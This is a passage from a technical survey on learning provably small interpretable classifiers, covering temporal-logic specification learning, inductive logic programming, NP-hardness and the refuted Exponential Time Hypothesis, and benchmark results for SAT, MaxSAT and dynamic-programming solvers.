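Real logs also contain errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) adapts Neider and Gavran's encoding to MaxSAT, which lets the formula misclassify some traces. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) instead allows for errors within the traces, treating each recorded trace as a stand-in for all the traces that differ from it in a few observations. Its formulas were closer to the true ones than those of an earlier SAT method.

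In other cases there are no bad traces, for example because recording one would mean crashing a car. The smallest formula is then "true", which fits every trace. Neider and Roy describe a method that sets a size limit and looks for a formula within it that fits all the good traces and is as strict as possible, meaning that any fitting formula within the limit that implies it is equivalent to it.

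Two papers also try to reduce the search or the number of examples. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) fills in templates from a restricted part of LTL, using 20 positive and 20 negative traces of six steps each. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the learner queries traces that distinguish candidate formulas instead of relying on a fixed sample.

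### Rules with variables

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules about relations. Suppose the known facts are parent(ann, bob) and parent(bob, cat). The pair (ann, cat) is a positive example of "grandparent", and (ann, bob) is a negative one. The rule to learn is

grandparent(X, Z) ← parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z)

Inductive logic programming (ILP) systems learn rules such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z", where X, Y and Z can stand for anyone. They often measure size by the number of *atoms*, which are statements such as parent(X, Y). This rule has three atoms, including its conclusion.

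A formula over yes/no features would have to name every person who could come between X and Z: "X is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Z, or X is a parent of Cat and Cat is a parent of Z", and so on. With 100 people, this takes 200 literals, and the formula would not apply to any other family.

*Bridging Deep Learning and Logic Programming for Explainability through ILP* (Dreossi, 2025) explains that an inductive logic programming (ILP) learner starts from background knowledge, examples and a description of the rules it may use. The description is needed because the number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of variables and conditions. With ten binary relations and three variables, there are 90 possible conditions and 4,005 ways to choose two of them. With four variables, there are 669,920 ways to choose three conditions, and about 224 billion possible programs with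 two such rules.

*ILASP* learns answer set programs, so its rules can also contain "not". It handles noise by giving each example a penalty, and it minimises the program's length plus the penalties for the examples that the program gets wrong. ILASP proposes a program, looks for an example that it gets wrong, works out which changes could fix that example, and adds them as a constraint before searching again. A related system, *FastLAS*, first narrows the allowed rules to a smaller set that still contains an optimal program. Unlike ILASP, it cannot learn recursive rules, which refer to the relation they define:

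ancestor(X, Z) ← parent(X, Z)
ancestor(X, Z) ← parent(X, Y), ancestor(Y, Z)

These two rules have five atoms and cover any number of generations.

### Learning from failed programs

*Popper*, a system by Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel, uses an answer set solver to propose programs from the smallest upward, and tests each one on the examples. Each failure also rules out other programs. If a program misses a positive example, adding conditions to its rules cannot fix that, because conditions can only make a rule apply to fewer cases. Adding more rules to a program that accepts a negative example cannot fix it either, because the program would still accept everything it did before.

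In the family example, the first candidate might be grandparent(X, Z) ← parent(X, Z). It misses (ann, cat) and wrongly accepts (ann, bob), so Popper discards it along with every program that adds conditions or rules to it. The reverse rule, grandparent(X, Z) ← parent(Z, X), also misses (ann, cat). The correct three-atom rule accepts (ann, cat) and rejects (ann, bob), and it is a smallest program because Popper has already ruled out all the shorter ones.

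A single wrong label could make this method discard the right program. The version for noisy data therefore minimises the *description length*, which is the program's size plus the number of examples it gets wrong. The empty program has size 0 and accepts nothing, so its total is the number of positive examples. The grandparent rule has a lower total only if there are at least four positive examples. The learner uses a MaxSAT solver to combine small rules into the program with the lowest total.

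### Inventing a new concept

Some ILP systems, including Popper, can define a relation that is not in the data. Suppose the facts list only mothers and fathers. Without a word for "parent", "grandparent" takes four rules, for the mother's mother, the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. These have 12 atoms. With an invented relation, seven are enough:

inv(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y)
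inv(X, Y) ← father(X, Y)
grandparent(X, Z) ← inv(X, Y), inv(Y, Z)

The invented relation "inv" means "parent", but the program doesn't name it, so the reader has to work this out. The reduction is larger for "great-grandparent", from 32 atoms to 8. For "grandmother", however, two direct rules have 6 atoms, and the version with "inv" has 7. A learner that minimises atoms therefore invents a relation only if reusing it removes more atoms than its definition adds. Allowing invention also enlarges the search, since the new relation can appear in any rule.

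### Rules for Alzheimer's disease

*LearnAD* (Andrews, Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of learning to brain scans of 304 people, half with Alzheimer's disease and half cognitively normal, matched by age and sex. The scans give the strength of the connections between 84 brain regions, which is too much data for the rule learner, so an ordinary decision tree first selects the three most useful connections. FastLAS then learns rules that predict the disease when certain connection strengths are above or below thresholds.

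| Model | Accuracy | Size in atoms |
|---|---|---|
| LearnAD with a decision tree as selector | 65.7% | 23 |
| Decision tree on all connections | 58.6% | 251 |
| Random forest on all connections | 69.9% | 797 |

The rules were about four percentage points less accurate than the random forest, which combines many decision trees, and had about 3% as many atoms. Guessing would be right half the time, so no model was accurate enough for diagnosis. Part of the rules' advantage over the decision tree comes from the selection step, since a tree that used only the selected connections reached 63.9% accuracy.

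The 23 atoms are not a proven minimum. To make the search feasible, Andrews and colleagues split the patients into three groups, learned rules for each group against all the healthy people, and combined the rules. A rule from one group may already cover patients in another, so a joint search could find a shorter set. The rules also concern named connections within one person's brain and make little use of variables that range over different objects, so LearnAD tests how well the method handles noise and thresholds more than how well it learns relations.

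One connection, between the left temporal pole and the left hippocampus, appeared in the rules in all ten repetitions. The hippocampus is important for forming memories and shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, so the choice is medically plausible. But each repetition used 90% of the same 304 people, so agreement between repetitions is weaker evidence than a result from new patients would be.

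## Why the search is hard and how large a problem it can handle

Andrews and colleagues had to divide their patients into groups before the rule learner could finish, and most exact methods reach a similar limit on tables of ordinary size. The search is hard because it requires the smallest formula; finding some formula that fits the data takes almost no time.

### Finding some formula that fits

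Fitting the eight-item table needs no search at all. Each item labelled 1 becomes a group of five literals that only its own row satisfies, and "or" joins the four groups:

(A ∧ ¬B ∧ C ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬E) ∨ (A ∧ B ∧ ¬C ∧ D ∧ E) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ C ∧ ¬D ∧ E) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ C ∧ D ∧ ¬E)

This formula classifies every row in the table correctly, but it uses 20 literals, while A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) uses three. It only reproduces the table's labels without generalising, since it labels all 24 unseen rows 0. On a table with 1,000 rows and 68 features, where half of the rows are labelled 1, the same method gives a formula with 34,000 literals.

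The recipe also minimises errors when identical rows have different labels. One gives each group of identical rows its most common label and then writes out the rows labelled 1. So neither fitting the data nor minimising errors is hard when the formula can be any length. Ten Cate shows that, for any fixed set of connectives, an algorithm can find a fitting formula, or report that none exists, in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

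A moderately short formula can still be useful, so one could ask for that instead of the smallest. ten Cate considers algorithms that run in polynomial time and return a fitting formula whose length may exceed the minimum by a polynomial factor, provided that the length grows more slowly than the number of examples. For formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", no such algorithm exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. A formula much shorter than the data it fits usually predicts new cases well, so the algorithm could learn any short hidden formula from examples, including formulas that cryptographers design to be unpredictable.

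### Why the smallest is NP-hard

NP is the class of yes/no questions for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Does this table have a perfect formula with at most ten literals?" is such a question, because a program can check a formula by running it on the rows. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, including SAT. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and whether one exists is the open P versus NP question.

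A small example shows why finding the smallest formula is NP-hard. Suppose four roads connect four junctions, A, B, C and D, in a ring, and a town wants cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera on at least one end of every road. In the learning version of this problem, each road is a row labelled 1 that contains the two junctions at its ends, and one extra row, labelled 0, contains no junctions.

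| Row | A | B | C | D | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road A–B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Road B–C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Road C–D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Road D–A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A formula that contains neither A nor B gives the row for road A–B the same label as the empty row. Every perfect formula must therefore contain at least one end of every road, so its features form a valid choice of camera sites. Conversely, joining the junctions of any valid choice with "or" gives a perfect formula. The smallest perfect formula, here A ∨ C or B ∨ D, therefore solves the camera problem. For arbitrary road maps, the camera problem is the vertex cover problem, which Karp proved NP-hard in 1972. The same argument applies to decision trees whose size is measured by inner nodes and decision lists whose size is measured by literals, because both can test the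 chosen junctions one after another.

Four older and newer results concern related problems, and they differ in what they minimise:

- Hyafil and Rivest (1976) are the usual reference for decision trees. As Narodytska and colleagues note, their proof concerns the average number of questions needed to classify an example, not the number of nodes. The two seven-node trees for the eight items show the difference: the tree that starts with B asks two questions of every item, and the one that starts with A asks 2.25 on average.
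- Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp (1996) showed that even approximate answers are hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a decision list within any constant factor of the smallest. They proved a similar result for decision trees under a somewhat stronger assumption.
- Masek showed in 1979 that finding the DNF with the fewest groups is NP-hard even if the input lists all 2ⁿ rows.
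- Hirahara (2022) proved that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard when the function has a specified value on only some rows. The proof uses randomised reductions, so an efficient algorithm for circuits would give efficient randomised algorithms for all of NP.

Hirahara measures the input as a table of all 2ⁿ rows, including the blank ones. This allows an algorithm far more time than a dataset would, since a full table over 68 features has 2⁶⁸ rows, and makes hardness much more difficult to prove. For learning from an ordinary list of examples, the camera argument is enough to prove hardness.

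Restricting the language does not always make learning easier. If a formula may use only "and", the learner can easily find a perfect one, when one exists, by joining all the features that every row labelled 1 has and checking that no row labelled 0 has them all. If no perfect one exists, the learner must choose which rows to get wrong, which ten Cate's classification shows is hard. Even when some "and" gets 99.9% of the rows right, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find one that gets 51% right, unless P equals NP.

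### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not determine how much time a problem needs, so researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). This was the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with three literals per clause) needs 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false, with a proof checked in the Lean language. The new algorithm needs about 2 to the power of O(n log log n / √(log n)) steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, also formalised in Lean.

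The strong version of the hypothesis, SETH, also fails. Under SETH, the time needed for SAT comes arbitrarily close to the 2ⁿ steps of trying every assignment as clauses get longer.

Three results about small classifiers lose their support:

- Ilango proved in 2021 that, if ETH holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest formula with "and", "or" and "not" for a complete truth table.
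- Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2025), in *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search*, studied trees with at most s inner nodes and a limited number of errors. Trying every combination of s questions takes roughly the length of the input to the power s. If ETH holds, no algorithm can make that exponent grow more slowly than s, for example by reducing a ninth power to a cube when s is 9.
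- The same paper has a sharper bound that rests on SETH, for the case where the shape of the tree is given and only the questions remain to be chosen.

Even if ETH is false, faster algorithms may not exist, as Computational Complexity points out for such bounds in general. But these proofs would no longer give a reason to think so.

The NP-hardness results do not depend on ETH, so its refutation does not affect them. Harviainen and colleagues also prove that choosing the questions for a tree of given shape is NP-hard even when all features are yes/no, no errors are allowed and no two examples of different classes differ in more than two features. The camera table has exactly this form. Their other hardness results, stated in terms of a class called W[1], need only an assumption weaker than ETH, which has not been refuted. The result of Hancock and colleagues for trees assumes that some problems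 in NP have no quasi-polynomial algorithms, which take 2 to the power of a polynomial in log n. The new algorithm is far too slow to contradict this assumption.

The new algorithm does not help practical solvers. The exponent in its running time falls below n extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent equals n at 65,536 variables and is still three quarters of n at 2⁶⁴ variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's parameters that the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Conflict-driven solvers never depended on ETH and remain the practical choice.

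### Rows, features and size

The number of examples, the number of features and the size of the smallest classifier affect the difficulty of an exact search in very different ways. For instance, Yu and colleagues' decision-set encoding can be applied to 1,000 examples with 68 features, using 10 positions. It then has 690 variables for the content of the positions (68 features and the class label, ten times), 10 for the signs and 10,000 to record which examples still match at each position. Converting the constraints into clauses brings the total to about 40,000 variables.

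The constraint that determines whether an example stays in a rule makes up most of the formula, with 10 × 1,000 × 68 = 680,000 feature mentions. Each mention becomes about three literals after conversion, so the solver reads roughly two million literals.

Once the solver has chosen the content and sign of the ten positions, the data determine the rest of the 40,000 variables, which are almost all of them. Each position has 2 × 69 = 138 possible entries, so there are at most 138¹⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ ways to fill all ten. A program testing a billion combinations per second would need about 80,000 years. The solver avoids most of this work because a single learned clause can exclude a vast number of combinations at once.

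Doubling any of the three quantities doubles the length of the formula, but the effect on the number of candidates differs enormously:

| Rows | Features | Positions | Feature mentions | Ways to fill the positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68 | 10 | 680,000 | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| 2,000 | 68 | 10 | 1,360,000 | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| 1,000 | 136 | 10 | 1,360,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 68 | 20 | 1,360,000 | 6.3 × 10⁴² |

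A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not necessarily speed up the learning problem, because its running time depends on the 40,000 variables, while the real choice amounts to about 71 yes/no decisions. Computational Complexity makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, where translation into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm brings no improvement.

Extra rows can make the search harder in a way the table does not show. A perfect classifier has to fit every row, so the smallest one tends to grow as rows are added. Narodytska and colleagues measured this on random samples of public datasets, with 20 samples of each size and a limit of 1,000 seconds. The averages below cover only the samples their solver finished.

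| Dataset | Rows in the sample | Features | Solved, of 20 | Nodes in the smallest tree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 86 | 21 | 20 | 18.8 | 75 s |
| Car | 172 | 21 | 3 | 23.7 | 684 s |
| Cancer | 44 | 89 | 20 | 9.0 | 6 s |
| Cancer | 89 | 89 | 14 | 12.9 | 110 s |
| Cancer | 112 | 89 | 3 | 14.3 | 282 s |
| Shuttle | 725 | 691 | 13 | 10.2 | 142 s |
| Shuttle | 1,450 | 691 | 9 | 11.7 | 409 s |

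A small table with a complicated pattern can be harder for the solver than a large one with a simple pattern. The solver finished 9 of 20 Shuttle samples with 1,450 rows but only 3 of 20 Car samples with 172 rows, even though the Shuttle samples also have far more features. The main difference is the size of the tree, about 12 nodes for Shuttle and 24 for Car.

The number of features matters most to methods that list candidate rules in advance, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with it. CORELS, the program behind the three-rule list for predicting arrests, has found provably optimal lists for datasets with hundreds of thousands of examples. But Yu and colleagues report that the datasets in the CORELS papers had at most 28 yes/no features and 189 candidate rules.

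### Decision trees in 2018

On small problems, the 2018 encoding was a large improvement. For the Mouse dataset, it found the smallest tree, with 15 nodes, and proved it minimal in 12.94 seconds. The SAT encoding of Bessiere and colleagues took 577 seconds, though on an older computer. For the Mux6 dataset, the 2018 encoding took 0.11 seconds to produce a 15-node tree.

Narodytska and colleagues had to shrink most larger datasets before they could solve them, either by sampling rows, as in the table above, or by keeping only the most informative features. The Shuttle dataset, with all 14,500 rows but only 5 of its 691 features, took a thousandth of a second, and the smallest tree had seven nodes. The Cancer dataset, with all 683 rows but only 9 of its 89 features, took 199 seconds, and the smallest tree had 35 nodes. Dropping features reduced accuracy on the training data by up to 15%. The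 older constraint-programming method could build trees of up to 300 nodes, which the SAT encoding could not, but it did not prove that its trees were the smallest possible.

### Decision sets and lists in 2021

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They built 1,065 problems from 71 public datasets, using five training splits and three binarisations of each, so many of the problems are closely related. The largest had 67,557 rows, and the number of features ranged from 3 to 384. Every program had 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per problem.

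| Method | Guarantee | Solved, of 1,065 |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPER, greedy rules | none | 1,048 |
| Sparse decision sets, λ = 0.5 | optimal for each class | 1,024 |
| CORELS, sparse decision lists | optimal among rules listed in advance | 1,016 |
| CN2, greedy rules | none | 975 |
| Sparse decision sets, λ = 0.05 | optimal for each class | 898 |
| Sparse decision lists, one class at a time | optimal for each class in a fixed order | 827 |
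| Sparse decision lists, all classes together | optimal | 688 |
| Perfect decision sets, fewest rules | fewest rules | 579 |
| Perfect decision lists, one class at a time | smallest for each class in a fixed order | 369 |
| Perfect decision sets, one class at a time | smallest | 350 |
| Perfect decision lists, all classes together | smallest | 261 |
| Perfect decision sets, all classes together | smallest | 196 |

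The 898 problems solved at λ = 0.05 are a better measure of the method than the 1,024 solved at λ = 0.5, where more than 400 of the solutions are a single class label. At λ = 0.05, an extra literal must correct errors on at least 5% of the examples, which keeps the classifiers small and the search short. A perfect classifier cannot allow errors in exchange for a smaller size, and the joint search for perfect decision sets solved fewer than one problem in five.

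RIPPER's lead over the exact methods is not surprising, since it builds its rules greedily and proves nothing about them. It still failed to finish 17 problems within the 30-minute limit, which shows that the results also depend on how well a program is written.

### Free-form formulas in 2024

The answer set programs of Jaakkola and colleagues took much longer, although their formulas averaged fewer than nine symbols. Each run used eight processor cores. The table gives the average time per training split, with ten splits for each dataset.

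| Dataset | Median | Chosen threshold | Chosen interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 69 h | 27 h | 78 h |
| Breast cancer | 37 min | 68 min | 27 h |
| Diabetes | 19 s | 17 h | 53 h |
| German credit | 41 h | 55 h | 29 h |
| Heart disease | 2 min | 64 min | 33 h |
| Hepatitis | 47 s | 2 min | 7 h |
| Student dropout | 72 h | 133 h | 104 h |

The slowest entry, 480,024 seconds, is more than five and a half days. Some averages exceed the 72-hour time limit, so the limit presumably applied to each search within a split rather than to the whole split. The two comparison methods, random forests and XGBoost (which also combines many decision trees), took less than five minutes on a laptop.

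Letting the solver choose thresholds was slower than using medians on six of the seven datasets. It was faster on the bank data, probably because the program stopped at shorter formulas there.

Allowing errors also makes it harder to reject bad partial formulas. In a search for a perfect classifier, the solver can reject a partial formula over one misclassified row. If errors are allowed and the best formula so far makes 250 on 900 rows, the solver must first prove that every completion of the partial formula makes at least 250.

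Jaakkola and colleagues argue that exponential growth is the wrong measure for their method. Long formulas are hard to read and tend to overfit, so the program usually stops after a few symbols. Their experiments partly support this, since most runs stopped before the time limit, but the student dropout runs did not. A method that takes days to find a seven-symbol formula is hard to use when the data change every week.

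### Witty and the limits of exact search

The newest solver in this comparison, Witty by Staus and colleagues, finds the smallest perfect decision tree without using SAT, by repairing a tree one mistake at a time. Every leaf has a *witness*, an example that must stay in that leaf. The program picks a misclassified example and tries every question that separates that example from the witness of its current leaf, each time adding a new leaf with the example as its witness.

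On the eight items, Witty could start with a single leaf of class 0 whose witness is item 4. Item 5 is misclassified and differs from item 4 only in B, so the first question must be about B. Items 2, 7 and 8 are now misclassified. Item 8 differs from the witness of its leaf, item 5, only in C and D. The new question can be about either one and can go directly above that leaf or above the root, so there are four possibilities. One is to ask about C in the branch without B, which corrects items 7 and 8. A question about A in the branch with B then separates item 2 from item 4, which completes the tree with three inner nodes. If a tree reaches the allowed number of questions and still misclassifies items, the program backtracks. The limit starts at one question and rises by one after each failed search.

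Staus and colleagues also give the program ways to abandon a branch early. For example, if 60 examples are misclassified and no single new question could correct more than 20 of them, the tree needs at least three more questions, so the program can abandon the branch if the limit allows only two. Together, their improvements made the program 324 times faster on average than a plain implementation (median 84 times).

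For n examples, the running time is provably at most proportional to (δ × D × log s)ˢ × s × n. Here s is the number of inner nodes in the smallest tree, D is the largest number of different values in any column, and δ is the largest number of features in which two examples differ. Doubling the number of examples at most doubles this bound, while each additional inner node multiplies it by more than δ × D. The bound does not depend on the total number of features, because only the features that distinguish examples matter.

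This guarantee holds only for perfect trees. Harviainen and colleagues show that once a tree may make a given number of errors, the problem is W[1]-hard in the size of the tree, even if all features are yes/no and examples of different classes differ in at most two of them. This makes a bound like Witty's, in which the exponent depends on s but the factor for the number of examples does not, very unlikely. In practice, sparse classifiers are often easier to find than perfect ones, as the 2021 comparison showed, because they are smaller, whereas the theory concerns trees of the same size.

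On 700 benchmark problems, Witty solved 388. MurTree, a 2022 solver that stores and reuses the best trees for subsets of the data, solved 371, the most of the three earlier solvers tested. Excluding problems that both programs solved in under a second, Witty was on average 32 times faster than MurTree and 61 times faster than the SAT-based solvers. The median speedups were 7 and 25 times, so a few very large speedups raise the averages. Witty did especially well on columns with many different values, since it works on numbers directly instead of binarising them.

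A 32-fold speedup thus made only 17 more problems solvable, as expected when running time grows exponentially with tree size. If each additional question multiplies the time by 20, a program 32 times faster can handle trees with about one more question. According to Staus and colleagues, provably optimal trees can be found for datasets of up to several hundred examples.

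## Ways to reach larger datasets and what each gives up

The limit of several hundred examples that Staus and colleagues give applies to guaranteeing that a tree makes no training errors and that no smaller tree does as well. Programs for larger tables offer only part of this guarantee, or offer it for only part of the problem.

### Using fewer rows

The simplest way to shrink the problem is to run the solver on a random sample, as Narodytska and colleagues did with many of their larger tables. The proof of minimality then applies only to the sample. The smallest perfect tree for the full table can be larger than the one for the sample but never smaller, because any tree that fits the full table also fits the sample.

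A program can keep the full guarantee while starting from only a few rows. It finds the smallest classifier for those rows, tests it on all the others, adds a row that the classifier gets wrong, and searches again. Once a classifier fits the whole table, it is the smallest one that does, because nothing smaller fits even the rows used so far. In the eight-item table, any formula that fits items 2 to 7 needs at least six symbols. If the solver returns A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) for those items, the program only has to test it on items 1 and 8. This helps less when the pattern is complicated, because the search may then need most of the rows.

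### Choosing a few features first

Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*, keep every row and cut the features down to at most ten. With so few features, a program can find the most accurate formula by counting the labels in each group of identical rows and choosing the more common one. For the eight items and the features A, B and C, the groups are:

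| A | B | C | Items | Labelled 1 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5, 6 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7, 8 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

Joining the groups with answer 1 gives (A ∧ ¬B ∧ C) ∨ (A ∧ B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ C). A standard simplifier shortens this to (¬B ∧ C) ∨ (A ∧ B ∧ ¬C), which has five literals, two more than A ∨ (C ∧ ¬B). It is longer because the counting method assigns 0 to the two combinations that no item has, A alone and all three features together, and the simplifier has to preserve those labels.

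Ten features allow at most 1,024 groups, so the running time grows only in proportion to the number of rows. The largest table, Covertype, has 423,680 rows and 54 features, and each training split took less than an hour on a laptop. The same group's earlier answer set programs took days on some tables with a few thousand rows.

This method returns a formula that makes as few training errors as any formula over the chosen features, however long. The choice of features has no such guarantee, because the program relies on three standard statistical tests that score each feature separately. For the eight items, two of the tests rank A and C highest and give B and D the same score. If D gets the third place, items 4 and 5 become identical on the chosen features, and every formula misclassifies one of them. Parity is the extreme case, since each feature on its own gives no information about the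 label. Jaakkola and colleagues reduce the risk by trying all three tests and keeping the one that does best on held-back data.

The method also uses held-back data to set the number of features, taking the smallest number whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. On eight of 12 datasets, the formulas used fewer than four features on average. The method doesn't minimise formula length, so a formula over seven or eight features can have dozens of groups of literals.

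Jaakkola and colleagues also prove how many rows are enough for the learned formula to be nearly as accurate on new cases as the best formula over the same features. For three features and a 99% chance of coming within five percentage points, they give 18,887 rows. Their bound actually works out to about 378,000, because they divided by 0.05 instead of 0.05². Their conclusion that the largest tables are big enough still holds, since a standard argument that counts the 256 yes/no functions of three features lowers the requirement to about 8,700 rows. Both bounds assume that the features are fixed in advance, but the method picks them from the same data.

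*SAT-based Decision Tree Learning for Large Data Sets* (Schidler and Szeider, 2024) describes several ways to limit the number of features created from numeric columns, such as keeping only a few quantiles or only the thresholds that a greedy tree already uses. Dropping thresholds can exclude the smallest tree. The paper also describes a SAT encoding that avoids this problem by leaving the thresholds out. The solver chooses a column for each question and a direction for each example, and the constraints keep the directions consistent. For example, if a 30-year-old goes left at a question about age, everyone younger who reaches that question must go left too.

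### One batch after another

MLIC, Malioutov and Meel's MaxSAT learner, puts all the examples into one query. Ghosh and Meel (2020) found that the solver's running time grows faster than the square of the query's length, so ten queries a tenth as long would take less than a tenth of the time in total. Their learner, IMLI, therefore divides the examples into batches and solves one query per batch.

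Each IMLI query carries over the previous rule through its soft clauses. MLIC's soft clauses favour leaving out every literal, while IMLI's favour keeping the previous rule unchanged, so adding or removing a literal adds a penalty of 1.

Suppose IMLI learns a CNF with two clauses from the eight items, in two batches of four and at a price of 5 per error. For items 1 to 4 the cheapest formula is A, written as A ∧ A to fill both clauses. Items 5 to 8 all lack A, so each clause needs a new literal. Three formulas reach the minimum cost of 2:

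- (A ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ ¬B)
- (A ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ C)
- (A ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ ¬A)

Only the first of these formulas fits the whole table. The other two reduce to A ∨ C, which misclassifies item 4. The query for the second batch does not contain item 4, so the solver may return any of the three.

Each batch's rule is optimal for its own query, but the final rule is not guaranteed to be optimal for the full table. On the iris flower data, the solver lowered the limit on petal width from 1.8 to 1.5 centimetres in the second batch and returned it to 1.8 in the fourth. IMLI also loses MLIC's guarantee that raising λ never shortens the formula, and on a Parkinson's disease dataset its rules became shorter as λ rose.

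In exchange, IMLI was up to a thousand times faster. On the largest table, with 49,999 rows and 1,050 features, it took about a minute, while MLIC reached its 1,000-second limit. IMLI's test accuracy was 1.1 percentage points lower on average. Using more batches made the rules shorter, since fitting fewer examples at a time takes fewer literals, but lowered their accuracy on held-out data.

### Listing the rules before choosing among them

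Ignatiev and colleagues avoid the long encoding of Yu and colleagues by searching for individual rules. A rule for class 1 must match at least one item labelled 1 and no item labelled 0, and it may not contain a superfluous literal. A MaxSAT solver finds the shortest such rule, an added clause excludes it, and the solver continues with the next until none are left. The eight items have eight of these rules:

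| Rule for class 1 | Items it matches |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 |
| ¬B ∧ C | 1, 5, 6 |
| ¬B ∧ ¬D | 1, 5 |
| C ∧ ¬E | 1, 6 |
| C ∧ D | 6 |
| ¬D ∧ ¬E | 1 |
| B ∧ ¬C ∧ E | 2 |
| B ∧ D ∧ E | 2 |

The program then chooses the set of rules with the fewest total literals that together match items 1, 2, 5 and 6. This is the *set cover* problem, which integer-programming solvers handle well. Here it chooses two rules, A and ¬B ∧ C, with three literals in total. The list contains every rule that a smallest decision set could need, so the result is provably a smallest perfect decision set, as it is with the single large encoding.

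The list can be very long, with 19,604 rules on average and 326,399 at most on the benchmarks. To shorten it, Ignatiev and colleagues exclude any new rule whose matched items are all matched by a single earlier rule. This is safe because the solver finds short rules first, so the earlier rule is at least as short as the excluded one. If the solver finds A first and ¬B ∧ C second, no further rule qualifies, and the list for the eight items has two rules instead of eight. On the benchmarks the average fell to 564 rules.

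Under the same time limit, the program solved 800 of the 1,065 benchmark problems, more than twice as many as the single encoding. Ignatiev and colleagues do not break down the solved problems by size. Some of the decision sets that the program proved minimal had thousands of literals, so no readable perfect decision set exists for those tables. The method gives up sparse classifiers because it requires error-free rules and removes conflicting rows beforehand.

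*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of rules from an ensemble of decision trees. Its program repeatedly picks the rule that matches the most examples and discards rules that overlap with it too much. The paper states a theorem that the chosen rules always match at least a certain fraction of the examples the best choice would match, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose ten rules match ten examples each without overlapping, and an eleventh matches one example from each of them plus one more. With an overlap limit of 5% and at most ten rules, the program picks the eleventh rule first, which excludes the other ten. It matches 11 examples when 100 were possible, although the theorem guarantees at least 48%.

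### Repairing a greedy tree

Schidler and Szeider start with a complete decision tree from a fast greedy learner. Their program selects a part of the tree small enough for a SAT solver and looks for a shallower or smaller part that classifies the same examples equally well. If the solver finds one, the program swaps it in and moves on to another part. When the tree continues below the selected part, the encoding treats each lower subtree as an extra class weighted by its depth, so that a replacement can't make the whole tree deeper.

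Suppose the greedy tree for the eight items has depth 3, testing A, then B, then C, and the solver can handle only two questions at a time. The lower part, with B and C, is already as shallow as possible because items 3 to 8 need both questions. The upper part, with A and B, has to send items 1 and 2 to class 1, items 3 and 4 to class 0, and items 5 to 8 to the question about C. No single question separates items 5 to 8 from the others, so C can't move up. The repair stops at depth 3, although a solver that could handle all three questions at once would find the depth-2 tree with B at the root.

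The repaired tree is never more complex than the greedy one, but only its individual parts are optimal. Schidler and Szeider simplified the greedy tree in almost all their experiments, on tables with up to several thousand rows.

### Many rows but few features

*Dynamic programming* handles far more rows than SAT solvers do. After a tree's first split, the rows with that feature and the rows without it form two separate problems, which the program solves independently and stores for reuse. For example, the rows with C but without B need the same subtree whether the tree splits on B or C first. *Branch and bound* saves further work by skipping any problem whose lowest possible objective value is already higher than that of the best tree found so far.

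The number of smaller problems depends mainly on the number of features and the depth of the tree. With 68 features, three questions can lead to 400,928 groups of rows, four questions to 13 million and five to 334 million. Doubling the rows only doubles the work of counting the labels in each group, while doubling the features multiplies the number of groups after four questions by about 17.

GOSDT and MurTree, two solvers of this type, minimise training errors while penalising or limiting tree size, so they can prove that a tree is the best of its depth even if it makes errors. *RS-ORT* (2025) reports that a related program finds provably optimal regression trees for tables with 2 million rows, but it requires yes/no features. Many rows can still be a problem when trees are deeper. In *TT-SPARSE*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) ran GOSDT on Covertype with depth limits from three to seven,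 and it ran out of memory.

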